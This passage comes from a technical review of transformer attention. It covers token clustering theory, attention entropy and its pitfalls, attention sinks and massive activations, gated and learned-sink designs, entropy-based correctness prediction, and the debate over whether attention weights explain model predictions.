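Separate clusters can be stable even with identity matrices if the number of tokens $N$ and the number of dimensions grow together. Gao, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*, study this case in a model where tokens do not attend to themselves. They scale the dot products as transformers do, so the effective sharpness grows with $\sqrt{N}$, and in the limit attention between clusters vanishes. For a finite number of tokens, small clusters do merge eventually, after a time that scales as

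$$\tau \sim \frac{1}{N}\,e^{\beta\sqrt{N}\,\Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is 1 minus the largest cosine between clusters. With $\beta = \Delta = 1$, going from 100 to 400 tokens makes this time about 5,500 times longer. Simulations with 512 to 2,048 tokens fit the formula. There is no conflict with the theorems about a single cluster, which fix the number of tokens and then let time run without limit. Real transformers have a fixed and fairly small number of layers, so the long-lived clusters are more relevant to them than the eventual merger.

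Clusters in this model can be tight even when attention is spread widely. In a cluster of 500 tokens, each token spreads its attention evenly over the 499 others, so its attention entropy is high, whereas in a cluster of two, each token attends only to the other, so its entropy is zero.

Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, prove that random value matrices, which a transformer has before training, can prevent the collapse to a single cluster. Two tokens can even be drawn to opposite positions. With other matrices, the tokens may not settle at all. *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* (2026) reports simulations of 60 tokens whose movements appear chaotic, so that tiny differences in their starting positions grow over time. It leaves open whether trained transformers use such behaviour.

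### Experiments on trained models

Geshkovski and colleagues looked for tokens merging in a trained model, ALBERT-xlarge, using one Wikipedia paragraph. ALBERT applies the same layer repeatedly, which makes it closer to the theory than most transformers. The cosine similarities between tokens moved towards 1 over its 24 layers, and got closer still when the researchers ran it for 48.

*Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026) studies mathematically how training changes the way attention clusters tokens. In its account, attention first pulls the tokens towards a clustered state, and training then makes it possible for them to leave that state.

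The widest test so far is *Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. It covers four sizes of GPT-2, two of ALBERT, and BERT. The prompts include a Wikipedia article, part of the *Iliad* and some Python code, mostly 300 to 500 tokens long. For comparison, the experimenters also ran untrained versions of GPT-2 Large and ALBERT-base. Their main measure is the share of token pairs in a text with a cosine above 0.9:

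| Model | Share of pairs above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| ALBERT-base, untrained | 1.0 by about layer 3 |
| ALBERT-base, trained, 12 layers as in training | about 0 |
| ALBERT-base, trained, run for more layers | up to about 1.0 |
| ALBERT-xlarge, trained, 48 layers | below about 0.30 |
| GPT-2 Large, untrained | about 0.75 |
| GPT-2 Large and XL, trained | about 0.01–0.16 |
| GPT-2 Small, trained | up to about 0.87–0.97 |

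The post concludes that the architecture merges tokens by default and that the learned weights counteract this. The interaction energy supports this conclusion. It generally rose from layer to layer in the untrained models, as the theory predicts, but did not rise steadily in any experiment with a trained model.

The evidence that trained models resist this pull comes from only two models, because the others have no untrained version for comparison. In both, the difference between the trained and untrained versions is large. But GPT-2 Small has very similar token vectors even after training, and without an untrained version we can't tell whether training reduced the similarity. The results also don't show which weights are responsible, because training changes both attention and the feed-forward networks, and the theory leaves out the feed-forward networks.

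The measures also have weaknesses. The experimenters didn't subtract the average vector before computing cosines, which can make different tokens look alike. They also identified clusters with HDBSCAN, the density method, and counted as few as two tokens as a cluster. The post calls many of the stable groups semantic, but this label mainly separates groups of different words from repetitions of one word, and doesn't establish that the words share a meaning.

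### One text and many texts

The theory describes clusters of tokens within one text. Most concept studies instead cluster word occurrences from many texts. Two occurrences of "bank" in different texts never attend to each other, so attention can't pull them together directly.

Self-attention can even move tokens in different texts apart. Take two texts of two words each, "river bank" and "central bank", and suppose the vectors for the three different words start at right angles. With identity matrices and no masking, the two vectors in each text converge to the direction halfway between them. The two "bank" vectors start out identical and end 60 degrees apart. With causal masking, each "bank" vector converges to the vector of the word before it, so the two end 90 degrees apart.

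As with the untrained network in the previous section, this averaging could produce clusters that match the senses of "bank" across many texts, provided words such as "stream" and "river" already have similar vectors. The theory doesn't show that real models rely on this averaging.

Complete merging would destroy most concept clusters. With causal masking and an identity value matrix, every token would end at the position of its text's first token, so hidden states pooled from many texts would cluster by first word. If the tokens of all texts instead ended at the same two points, $\xi$ and $-\xi$, the clusters could carry at most 1 bit of information about any concept, too little to separate nouns, verbs and adjectives. Complete merging would therefore not produce the many part-of-speech and meaning clusters that researchers have found in BERT.

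Partial merging is a more realistic concern for studies that take many tokens from each text, since some of their clusters may just be tokens from the same sentence. This can explain little of Dalvi and colleagues' result, because they clustered fewer than one token per sentence on average, but Specht and colleagues took 20 per sentence. Counting how many different sentences contribute to each of Specht and colleagues' clusters, or repeating their analysis with one token per sentence, would show whether merging within sentences accounts for any of the clusters.

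## Attention entropy: what it measures and why it changes across layers

In the simplified models of the previous section, how fast tokens merge depends on how each one divides its attention. For a token at position $i$ with attention weights $a_{ij}$, the attention entropy is

$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij}\log a_{ij}$$

where a weight of zero contributes zero. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits. Natural logarithms give it in nats, which are about 1.44 bits each.

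If a head can attend to eight positions and every weight is 1/8, the entropy is 3 bits, the highest possible value for eight positions. If one weight is 0.93 and the other seven are 0.01 each, the large weight contributes 0.097 bits and the small ones contribute 0.465 bits together, for a total of 0.56 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of positions, which is 8 in the first case and about 1.5 in the second.

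The entropy is 0.56 bits whichever position gets the weight of 0.93, whether it holds the verb that settles the meaning of "bank", the word just before it, or a comma. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) note that entropy is similarly low for a head that always attends to the first token, one that attends to the previous token, and one in which each token attends to itself. So low entropy shows that attention is concentrated, but not that it is concentrated on anything relevant to a concept.

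### Text length and averaging

The maximum entropy is the logarithm of the number of positions a head can attend to. In a GPT-type model, attention entropy can reach 3 bits at the eighth token and 10 bits at the 1,024th. Researchers therefore often divide by this maximum to get a score from 0 to 1. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* for a transformer that makes predictions from tables. Each head had 4 positions to attend to in one of their datasets and 35 in the other, so the maximum raw entropies differed by a factor of about 2.6.

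Dividing entropy by the logarithm of the text's length may still not make texts of different lengths comparable. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained very small transformers on sequences of 96 tokens and tested them on longer ones. In the standard version, average entropy rose from 1.63 nats at 96 tokens to 3.76 nats at 768, or about 0.7 nats for each doubling. We would expect a rise of about 0.69 nats, the natural logarithm of 2, if each token kept spreading its attention over the same fraction of the text. Yet dividing the two entropies by the logarithm of the length gives 0.36 and 0.57, which suggests a large change. Comparing entropies at the same length is safer.

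It also matters whether we average before or after calculating entropy. Suppose eight heads each put 0.93 of their weight on a different one of eight positions and 0.01 on each of the others. Each head has an entropy of 0.56 bits, so the average entropy is also 0.56 bits. But if we average the attention weights first, every position gets (0.93 + 7 × 0.01)/8 = 0.125, and the entropy is 3 bits, as if no head concentrated on any position. Entropy is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies. Gupta and colleagues warn that averaging over inputs first causes the same error, and they calculate the entropy for each input before averaging.

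### Two other entropies

Papers on transformers also report the entropy of the hidden states and of the predicted next word. Both change across layers and are easy to confuse with attention entropy.

For the entropy of the hidden states, we put the hidden states of a text's tokens into a matrix $X$ with one row per token. The singular values $\sigma_j$ of this matrix measure how far the hidden states extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The entropy is

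$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j\log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

The entropy is low when most of the hidden states' total squared length lies along a few directions. A single token with a very long hidden state can make it low. For example, if a text has 100 tokens whose hidden states are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, the entropy is 6.64 bits. Stretching the first token's hidden state to length 100 lowers the entropy to 0.14 bits, even though the other 99 hidden states don't change.

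Next-word entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over its vocabulary when predicting the next word. At "bank" in "They fished from the bank", an attention head might give almost all its weight to "fished" while the model assigns similar probabilities to "of", "and", "until" and a full stop. Attention entropy would then be low and next-word entropy fairly high. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues estimated next-word entropy at each layer by applying the model's output matrix to that layer's hidden states, and found that it fell fastest towards the end of the network. Attention narrowed earlier, after the first few layers.

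### Different models, different courses

If concentrated attention were a sign that a model had sorted out its concepts, we might expect attention entropy to fall steadily from layer to layer. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured it in three language models on Wikipedia texts of up to 512 tokens:

| Model | Layers | Attention entropy |
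|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 24 | Falls steadily, from 3.91 nats at layer 1 to 0.79 at layer 23 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16 | Traces a W, with 0.91 nats at layer 3, 2.25 at layer 8 and 1.02 at layer 14 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | Oscillates and ends high, at 2.32 nats |

Only OPT-1.3B follows the expected pattern, with the effective number of attended positions falling from about 50 to about 2 across its layers. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the number rises from about 2.5 to 9.5 and then falls to 2.8. In GPT-2, it ends at about 10.

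Dangal and Shakya interpret OPT-1.3B's decline in entropy as gradual refinement. They suggest that LLaMA-3.2-1B first handles local grammar and then integrates the wider context in its middle layers. Both hypotheses are reasonable, but entropy doesn't test them because it doesn't show which words the heads attend to. When the researchers made heads attend more to function words such as "of" and "the", predictions barely improved overall. Entropy levels are also hard to compare across models because the values are raw, each model splits text into tokens in its own way, and the main description of the method covers averaging over positions and texts but not over heads.

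In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) found further variety in three models they had trained to solve puzzles with coloured grids. In Qwen3-1.7B, attention entropy started at 4 to 4.4 nats and fell only in the final layers. In Qwen1.5-MoE, it started at 5.5 to 6 nats, fell quickly to between 2 and 3, and dropped again around layer 20. T5Gemma reads the puzzle with one stack of layers and writes the answer with another, so the researchers measured how the second stack attends to the first. After training on small grids, the entropy of this attention stayed between about 4.6 and 6.3 nats through most of the layers. After training on large grids, it fell sharply from the middle layers onward and ended near 1.

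The researchers chose two puzzles that all three models solved after training on large grids and failed after training on small ones. The successful version of T5Gemma had much more concentrated attention than the unsuccessful one, but the two versions of Qwen3-1.7B had almost identical attention entropy profiles. Two puzzles are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show that a model can go from failure to success with hardly any change in its attention entropy. Nishat and colleagues write that lower entropy means more concentrated attention, "not better reasoning".

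### Attention sinks and massive activations

Much of the concentration of attention in trained models comes from attention sinks and has little to do with the content of the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, cites a finding that the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. In BERT, both the CLS and separator tokens can be sinks, and in vision transformers the sinks are patches of plain background.

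Dangal and Shakya came across the sink while measuring how attention declines with distance. Attention to a token 80 positions back was 80 to 92% lower than to a token 5 positions back, depending on the model. But at exactly 100 positions back, where their sampling could include the first token of the text, attention was 3.7 times as high as at 5 positions in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 2.6 times as high in OPT-1.3B.

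Sinks alone could produce entropies as low as those in the table. A head that puts 90% of its weight on the first of 512 tokens and spreads the rest evenly over the other 511 has an entropy of 0.95 nats, close to LLaMA-3.2-1B's minimum of 0.91. If we leave out the first token and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, the head's entropy is at its maximum, because the other tokens all have equal weight.

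The usual explanation of attention sinks is that softmax forces a head's weights to sum to 1, even when there is no relevant token to attend to. For example, a head that attends from verbs to their subjects must still distribute its weight at tokens that aren't verbs. The first token is a convenient place for this unneeded weight because every later token can attend to it.

Massive activations help the first token play this role. In one of the early layers, the feed-forward network adds a very large vector to the first token's hidden state, making a few of its coordinates thousands of times larger than usual. Because each layer only adds to the hidden state, these large values persist through later layers. They are also nearly the same for every text. A head can therefore learn matrices that give the first token a value vector close to zero and a key that matches almost any query.

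### When the first token's norm surges

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the connection between massive activations and sinks in six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters. They ran the models on 7,500 school mathematics problems. At each layer, they recorded the norm (length) of the first token's hidden state, the entropy of the hidden-state matrix, and the sink rate, which is the share of heads in which the first token gets at least 30% of the attention on average.

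The three quantities changed together. Typically within the first six layers, the first token's norm grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. At the same point, the hidden-state entropy fell below 0.5 bits and the sink rate rose towards 1. Changes in the norm from one layer to the next had average correlations of −0.9 with changes in the hidden-state entropy and 0.58 with changes in the sink rate one layer later. In training checkpoints of the Pythia models, all three effects appeared together after about 1,000 of the 143,000 steps.

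The fall in hidden-state entropy follows from the arithmetic. Let $M$ be the squared norm of the first token and $R$ the sum of the squared norms of all the others. The researchers prove that the largest singular value satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other hidden states align with the first. In the example with 100 tokens, $M$ is 10,000, $R$ is 99 and $\alpha$ is 0, so a single direction accounts for at least 99% of the total squared length. The researchers describe the low-entropy layers as compressed. But most of the measured compression comes from one token, and it is no evidence that the other tokens have gathered into groups. An analyst interested in those tokens would do better to leave the first one out.

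No such theorem connects massive activations with attention sinks, so the researchers tested the connection with an ablation. In LLaMA3 8B, they removed only what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the first token. The first token's norm then stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' norms. The sink rate, normally between 0.85 and 1, was 0 throughout the network, and the hidden-state entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02 bits.

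This is strong evidence that massive activations cause the sinks in that model. The picture is more complicated in Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, which build up their massive activations in several stages. The researchers had to remove all of them to eliminate the fall in hidden-state entropy. They also mention cases in which sinks remained after the hidden-state entropy had recovered.

The same study found that attention entropy, on the researchers' scale, was 0.7 to 0.75 in the first few layers and then dropped abruptly to between 0.3 and 0.4. The researchers propose that models work in three phases. In about the first 20% of the layers, tokens exchange information widely. From there to about 85%, sinks largely halt the exchange. In the last layers, the norms become more similar, and many heads shift from the first token to nearby ones, such as the previous or current token.

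Attention entropy stays low through the last two phases in most of the models, but for a different reason in each. In the middle layers many heads copy very little, while in the last layers they copy from specific neighbours. The entropy profile alone doesn't show this change. Bloom 1.7B is an exception to the low entropy, because its attention spreads out again near the end. The researchers attribute this to the way it encodes word order.

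One way to detect it is to measure how evenly positions receive attention, as well as how evenly they give it. Let $c_j$ be the share of all the attention in a text that goes to position $j$. With $T$ positions, the concentration of attention received is

$$C = 1 - \frac{-\sum_j c_j\log c_j}{\log T}$$

If all eight tokens in our example put 0.93 of their weight on the first token, $C$ is 0.81. If each puts 0.93 on itself, every position receives the same total weight, and $C$ is 0. The entropy of each token's weights is 0.56 bits in both cases.

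### Why sink heads copy almost nothing

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, found that the first token's value vector is close to zero in several standard models. Its term in the head's weighted sum therefore almost vanishes, which leaves

$$\text{output}_i \approx (1-a_{i1})\sum_{j>1}\frac{a_{ij}}{1-a_{i1}}\,v_j$$

The sum on the right is the head's average over the other tokens, with their weights rescaled to add to 1. The factor in front scales this average, so if the first token gets 95% of the weight, the head adds only 5% of the average to the hidden state. Fu and colleagues confirmed that the first token's value hardly matters by setting it to zero, which barely affected performance.

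The same low attention entropy can accompany very different output lengths. In the eight-position example, if the first token's value vector is zero and the other seven are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, putting the weight of 0.93 on an ordinary word gives an output of length about 0.93. Putting it on the first token gives an output of length only 0.026, about 1/35 as long. Attention entropy is 0.56 bits in both cases. Kobayashi and colleagues found the same effect earlier in BERT, where the separator token had large weights but short vectors.

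Entropy can even rise when a head starts to do something useful. If the head with 0.93 on the first token moves half of that weight to a word it responds to, each of the two positions has about 0.47. The head's entropy rises from 0.56 to 1.42 bits, although it now copies a specific word instead of almost nothing.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared the prompts that produced the strongest and weakest sinks among 20,000 web texts, and found that the strength of the sinks in the middle and last layers depended on the text. Some heads, however, contribute little whatever the text. Fu and colleagues cite studies in which researchers set the outputs of more than a quarter of heads to zero without reducing accuracy. Averaging entropy over all the heads in a layer therefore mixes active heads with nearly inactive ones. Even for a single head, entropy doesn't determine its effect on the output.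 Gupta and colleagues found two equally concentrated heads with very different effects.

### Newer attention designs

Some recent models give their heads another way to contribute nothing. OpenAI's GPT-OSS adds a learned number $s$ to the softmax:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(x_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(x_{ik}) + \exp(s)}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the scaled dot product of query and key. The weights on real tokens can now sum to less than 1, and the remainder goes to a sink that has no value vector. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next keeps the ordinary softmax but multiplies each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current hidden state.

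Studies disagree about whether GPT-OSS still has attention sinks on real tokens. Fu and colleagues show attention maps from GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next in which the first token no longer stands out. But Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that many heads in GPT-OSS still concentrate on the first token, especially in the middle layers. The share of these heads rises and falls from layer to layer, probably because every other layer can attend only to nearby tokens. They suggest that the model still needs the first token because the learned sink can't add a constant vector to the output. Their count covers all the heads in each layer, so it is better evidence than a selection of maps.

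The evidence for gates is stronger, at least in large models. Rizwan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Qiu and colleagues on a model with 15 billion parameters, in which gates reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. The average size of the largest activation fell from about 1,053 to about 94. When all heads shared one gate, activations also shrank but the first token still received 30.1% of the attention, so activations can shrink even when the first token keeps much of its attention.

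In Rizwan and colleagues' models, which have only about a million parameters, the gate reduced the first token's share of attention from 31.6% to 26.1%. The researchers call this result inconclusive because the share ranged from 8.9% to 45.5% across three training runs without a gate. The gates in these small models were also 0.69 open on average, compared with 0.12 in the large model, which suggests the small models' gates had not yet learned to close.

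Changing the training objective had a clearer effect. When the researchers trained the ungated model to predict only the answer at the end, instead of every token in the sequence, the first token's share of attention fell from 31.6% to 4.9%. The model answered about as many questions correctly as before, though both scores were only slightly better than choosing among the candidate answers at random. The result fits the softmax explanation, since a head that has to produce an output at every position will often have no useful token to attend to.

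These designs make attention entropy harder to interpret. Suppose a GPT-OSS head has a score of 0 for each of eight tokens and a learned $s$ of 5. Together, the tokens then get about 5% of the weight, split equally. The entropy is 3 bits if we rescale their weights to sum to 1, but 0.44 bits if we count the learned sink as a ninth position. In a gated model, the weights sum to 1 as usual, but a head can concentrate on "fished" while its gate is almost closed. Fu and colleagues found many nearly inactive heads in every design they examined, so removing sinks doesn't make all heads contribute.

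### How training favours concentrated attention

Gradient-based training may also concentrate attention, even if the task doesn't require it. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, studied a simplified attention head whose output is a weighted sum of value vectors. Training can adjust both the vectors and the scores that determine their weights. Equal weights on many vectors can produce the same output as all the weight on a single vector, so any preference between the two must come from training.

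Let $u_i$ measure how far the value vector at position $i$ points in the direction that reduces the error, and let $z_i$ be the position's score before the softmax. For a yes-or-no classification task, training changes them at the rates

$$\dot u_i \propto a_i, \qquad \dot z_i \propto a_i\Big(u_i - \sum_j a_j u_j\Big)$$

A position's value vector improves faster when the position gets more attention, and its attention score rises when its vector is better than average. Suppose two positions start with equal weights and $u$ values of 1.1 and 0.9. The weighted average is 1, so the first position's score rises and the second's falls. The first position then has more weight, so its value vector improves faster and the gap widens. Varre and colleagues prove that, with this kind of task and slightly unequal starting values, one position eventually gets all the weight.

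For tasks that require a specific numerical output, the error reaches zero early, so the process stops when the weights are only partly concentrated. The researchers did not see the effect when they replaced the softmax with a sigmoid function, which calculates each weight separately. They also compared two 7-billion-parameter language models that differed mainly in this function, and attention was much more concentrated in the softmax model. This comparison is more relevant to language models than the proofs are, because the proofs assume that every update points towards a fixed target, which isn't generally true of such models.

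In another experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to sort sequences into classes. Each sequence contained only tokens unique to its class, so any single token identified the class and equal attention would have worked perfectly. In the softmax model with one layer and one head, changing one token was often enough to reverse the prediction, as we would expect if the head relied on very few tokens. The problem lessened with more heads and layers, since different heads concentrated on different tokens. In studies of concepts, then, a sharply focused head may be attending to just one of many equally informative words, and entropy can fall during training without the model learning a new distinction.

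### Predicting whether an answer is correct

Attention entropy can still be informative about what a model will get right. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, used a close relative of Shannon entropy, the 2-Rényi entropy $H_2 = -\log\sum_j a_{ij}^2$. They converted it into a score for each head:

$$1 - \exp(-H_2) = 1 - \sum_j a_{ij}^2$$

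For our eight positions, this score is 0.875 when the weights are equal and 0.13 when one weight is 0.93. The score also measures how much the attention weights would shift if the pre-softmax values changed slightly. The researchers therefore reasoned that further training would hardly alter concentrated heads, and that answers based on such heads are more likely to reflect well-learned associations. In checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2-1B, the score did fall on trivia questions the model had just learned to answer, but only by about 0.0035.

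The practical test used five language models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and five sets of questions, on trivia, medicine, mathematics, fact-checking and combining facts from several documents. For each answer, the researchers averaged the score over all heads and tokens, and predicted that answers with a higher average were more likely to be wrong. They measured success by the AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

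The average AUROC was 0.736, compared with 0.646 for the entropy of the predicted next word and 0.655 for the model's own stated confidence. Results ranged from 0.63 for fact-checking to 0.88 for mathematics. A probe trained on the scores of individual heads reached 0.867 on the kind of questions it was trained on, nearly the same as a probe trained on hidden states (0.868). On a different kind of question, the probe trained on head scores did no better than the simple average.

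These are good results for a measure that takes almost no extra computation. They show that the spread of attention contains information about whether an answer is correct, but they don't explain why. For example, wrong answers may come from harder questions with longer written reasoning, and longer texts tend to spread attention more widely. Consistent with this, the method worked best on models that write out their reasoning first, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.82. It was weaker on Llama-3.1-8B, which doesn't write out its reasoning first, and next-word entropy was a better predictor for that model.

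## Whether attention patterns explain what a model does

Besides calculating attention entropy, researchers read a head's weights directly from an attention map, a grid that shows how much each token attends to every other. In the first section's example, a head at "bank" gives 73% of its weight to "fished". A reader might conclude that the model used "fished" to work out which kind of bank the sentence means. In 2019, two pairs of researchers disagreed about whether such conclusions are justified.

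### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mostly studied BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions and compute a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of the hidden states, and the model made its prediction from that average. The tasks included judging film reviews, detecting diabetes in hospital discharge summaries, answering questions, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

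Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, words with large weights should also matter by other measures. Their measures included the gradient, which shows how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word's input, and how much the prediction changed when they left the word out. They compared the word rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For IMDb film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, which means the rankings agreed on a little over two thirds of pairs. Unrelated rankings would agree on half. Averages for the other datasets ranged from 0.08 to 0.47.

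Replacing the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately greatly improved agreement, to between 0.48 and 0.84. This suggests that agreement was poor with the BiLSTM because its hidden state at one word also contains information about the words around it, so a large weight on that position needn't mean that the word itself is important.

A second test kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. For one negative review, the model's original weights were largest on "waste", which suggests that this word was the main reason for its prediction. Different weights, largest on "was", gave the same prediction.

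Different attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose the hidden states of three words contribute 4, 2 and 0 to a score, and the model's output is the weighted average of these numbers. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0, 1 and 0. The two sets put weight on entirely different words, and their entropies are 1 bit and 0 bits.

For each text, Jain and Wallace searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the predicted probabilities by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In many cases, they found weights that hardly overlapped with the originals. The main exception was the summaries of patients who had diabetes, probably because a few words in such a summary are enough to determine the diagnosis.

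*Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) reports a similar result for recurrent classifiers that attend to whole sentences. Removing the sentence with the most attention left the decision unchanged in at least 84% of cases in each of four datasets, although most texts had ten sentences or fewer.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the poor correlations but disputed the second test. They argued that finding another possible explanation doesn't make the first one wrong. Jain and Wallace had also found their alternative weights separately for each text, after detaching them from the part of the model that computes attention, so they had not shown that any one model would produce all these weights.

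Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention by training BiLSTMs that gave every word equal attention weight. On news articles, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention there can't explain much, whatever its pattern. On the diabetes task, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained models from eight random seeds. For patients without diabetes, attention varied so much between seeds that the very different weights Jain and Wallace had found were less surprising.

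They then trained a complete model to match the original predictions while making its attention as different as possible. On IMDb, the new model had an F1 score of 0.905, about the same as the original, and its attention differed from the original's by 0.615 on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. Jain and Wallace were therefore right that very different attention can accompany the same predictions, even within a single coherent model.

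But the two sets of weights were not equally useful elsewhere. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that saw each word in isolation and averaged its results using weights from one of four sources:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
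| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights did best or nearly best on every task, so they contain information about which words matter. This doesn't show that the BiLSTM used the words in the same way. The model trained to attend differently could make good predictions from the hidden state at "was" if that state contained information from the nearby word "waste". The simple network receives only the word "was", so the same weights wouldn't help it make good predictions.

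Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains what a model does depends on what we want from an explanation. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, while a faithful one describes how the model reached its output. Their results support attention as a source of plausible explanations but give little reason to treat it as the only faithful one.

How well attention weights explain a model's output also depends on the type of attention. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) estimated how much information each hidden state carries about the output. The ranking of hidden states by attention matched the ranking by information most consistently for BiLSTMs with additive attention, which computes its scores with a small network. The match was worse for scaled dot-product attention, which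 transformers use.

### What an attention map leaves out

The models in this debate had one attention layer, whereas BERT-base has 144 heads in 12 layers, which makes its attention maps harder to interpret.

An attention map omits the value vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed replacing the weight $a_{ij}$ with the length of what the head adds, $\lVert a_{ij} f(x_j)\rVert$, where $f(x_j)$ is the value vector after the head's output matrix. Apart from the separator token, this change matters most for common words. In BERT, $f(x_j)$ tended to be longer for rarer words (a rank correlation of 0.75), while attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency (0.06). BERT therefore reduces the influence of words such as "the" in a way that an attention map doesn't show. In a German-to-English translation model, matching source words to their translations was also more accurate with $\lVert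 a_{ij} f(x_j)\rVert$ than with the attention weights.

The length of a weighted value vector still leaves out its direction. If a head gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two value vectors, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each contributes a vector of length 0.5, but the two cancel and the head adds nothing.

The map also omits the token's own vector, which each layer carries forward. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured how much of a token's new vector comes from other tokens:

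$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \text{part from other tokens}\rVert}{\lVert \text{part from other tokens}\rVert + \lVert \text{part from token } i\rVert}$$

If only attention weights are counted, other tokens contribute an average of 97% of a token's new representation in BERT-base. The figure falls to 85% when the lengths of the value vectors are included, to 22% when the vector carried forward by the residual connection is also included, and to 19% with layer normalization as well. Attention therefore adds little from other tokens compared with what the token already had, but a small addition can still be decisive if it points in a direction that later layers use.

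These additions accumulate, so a position in a later layer no longer represents just its own word. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each hidden state in BERT. A token's median contribution to the hidden state at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. At 30% of positions in the last two layers, a different token contributed the most. If a head in layer 11 attends to the position of "fished", it may be reading information that originated at "They" or "from".

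Brunner and colleagues could still identify the original token from 93% of last-layer hidden states by applying a linear map and finding the nearest input vector. So a hidden state can preserve its token's identity even when most of its content comes from elsewhere.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to account for mixing by combining the attention maps of successive layers. Their simpler method, attention rollout, averages each layer's map with an identity matrix that represents the vector carried forward, then multiplies the results together. Rollout agreed with importance measures based on ablation and gradients better than raw attention did. But it still ignores value vectors, and it assumes that attention and the vector carried forward contribute equally, an assumption the 19% figure contradicts.

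Attention maps also leave out feed-forward networks, which can't bring in information from other words but can amplify or cancel what attention has brought in. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) found that these networks change the contributions of different input words.

Finally, even a single head's output doesn't determine its attention weights if the text is long enough. Each head in BERT-base produces 64 numbers. For a text of 128 tokens, the weights must give the right 64 numbers and sum to 1, which makes 65 conditions on 128 unknowns. Brunner and colleagues prove that infinitely many sets of positive weights then give the same output. The three-word example works the same way, because adding any multiple of (1, −2, 1) to its weights leaves both their sum and the output unchanged.

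As in the 2019 debate, the model computes only one of these sets, so the existence of the others doesn't make its actual weights wrong. But it does mean that part of an attention map can have no effect on the output. When Brunner and colleagues removed that part from BERT's attention, the peak on the separator token in the middle layers disappeared.

### Two heads with the same entropy

Gupta and colleagues compared attention entropy with the effect of removing a head. Their model for tables, TabPFN-2.5, has 18 layers, each with three heads that move information between columns. In one dataset the model had to predict $y = ab + c$ from the columns $a$, $b$ and $c$.

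In the first layer, two heads had a normalised entropy of 0.22. With four positions to attend to, that corresponds to putting about 94% of the weight on one of them. Removing one of these heads changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the largest effect of either of the other two heads at any layer. Removing the other low-entropy head had almost no effect. In a second dataset, with 50 columns, the same two heads again had similar entropies in the first layer (0.22 and 0.24) but very different effects.

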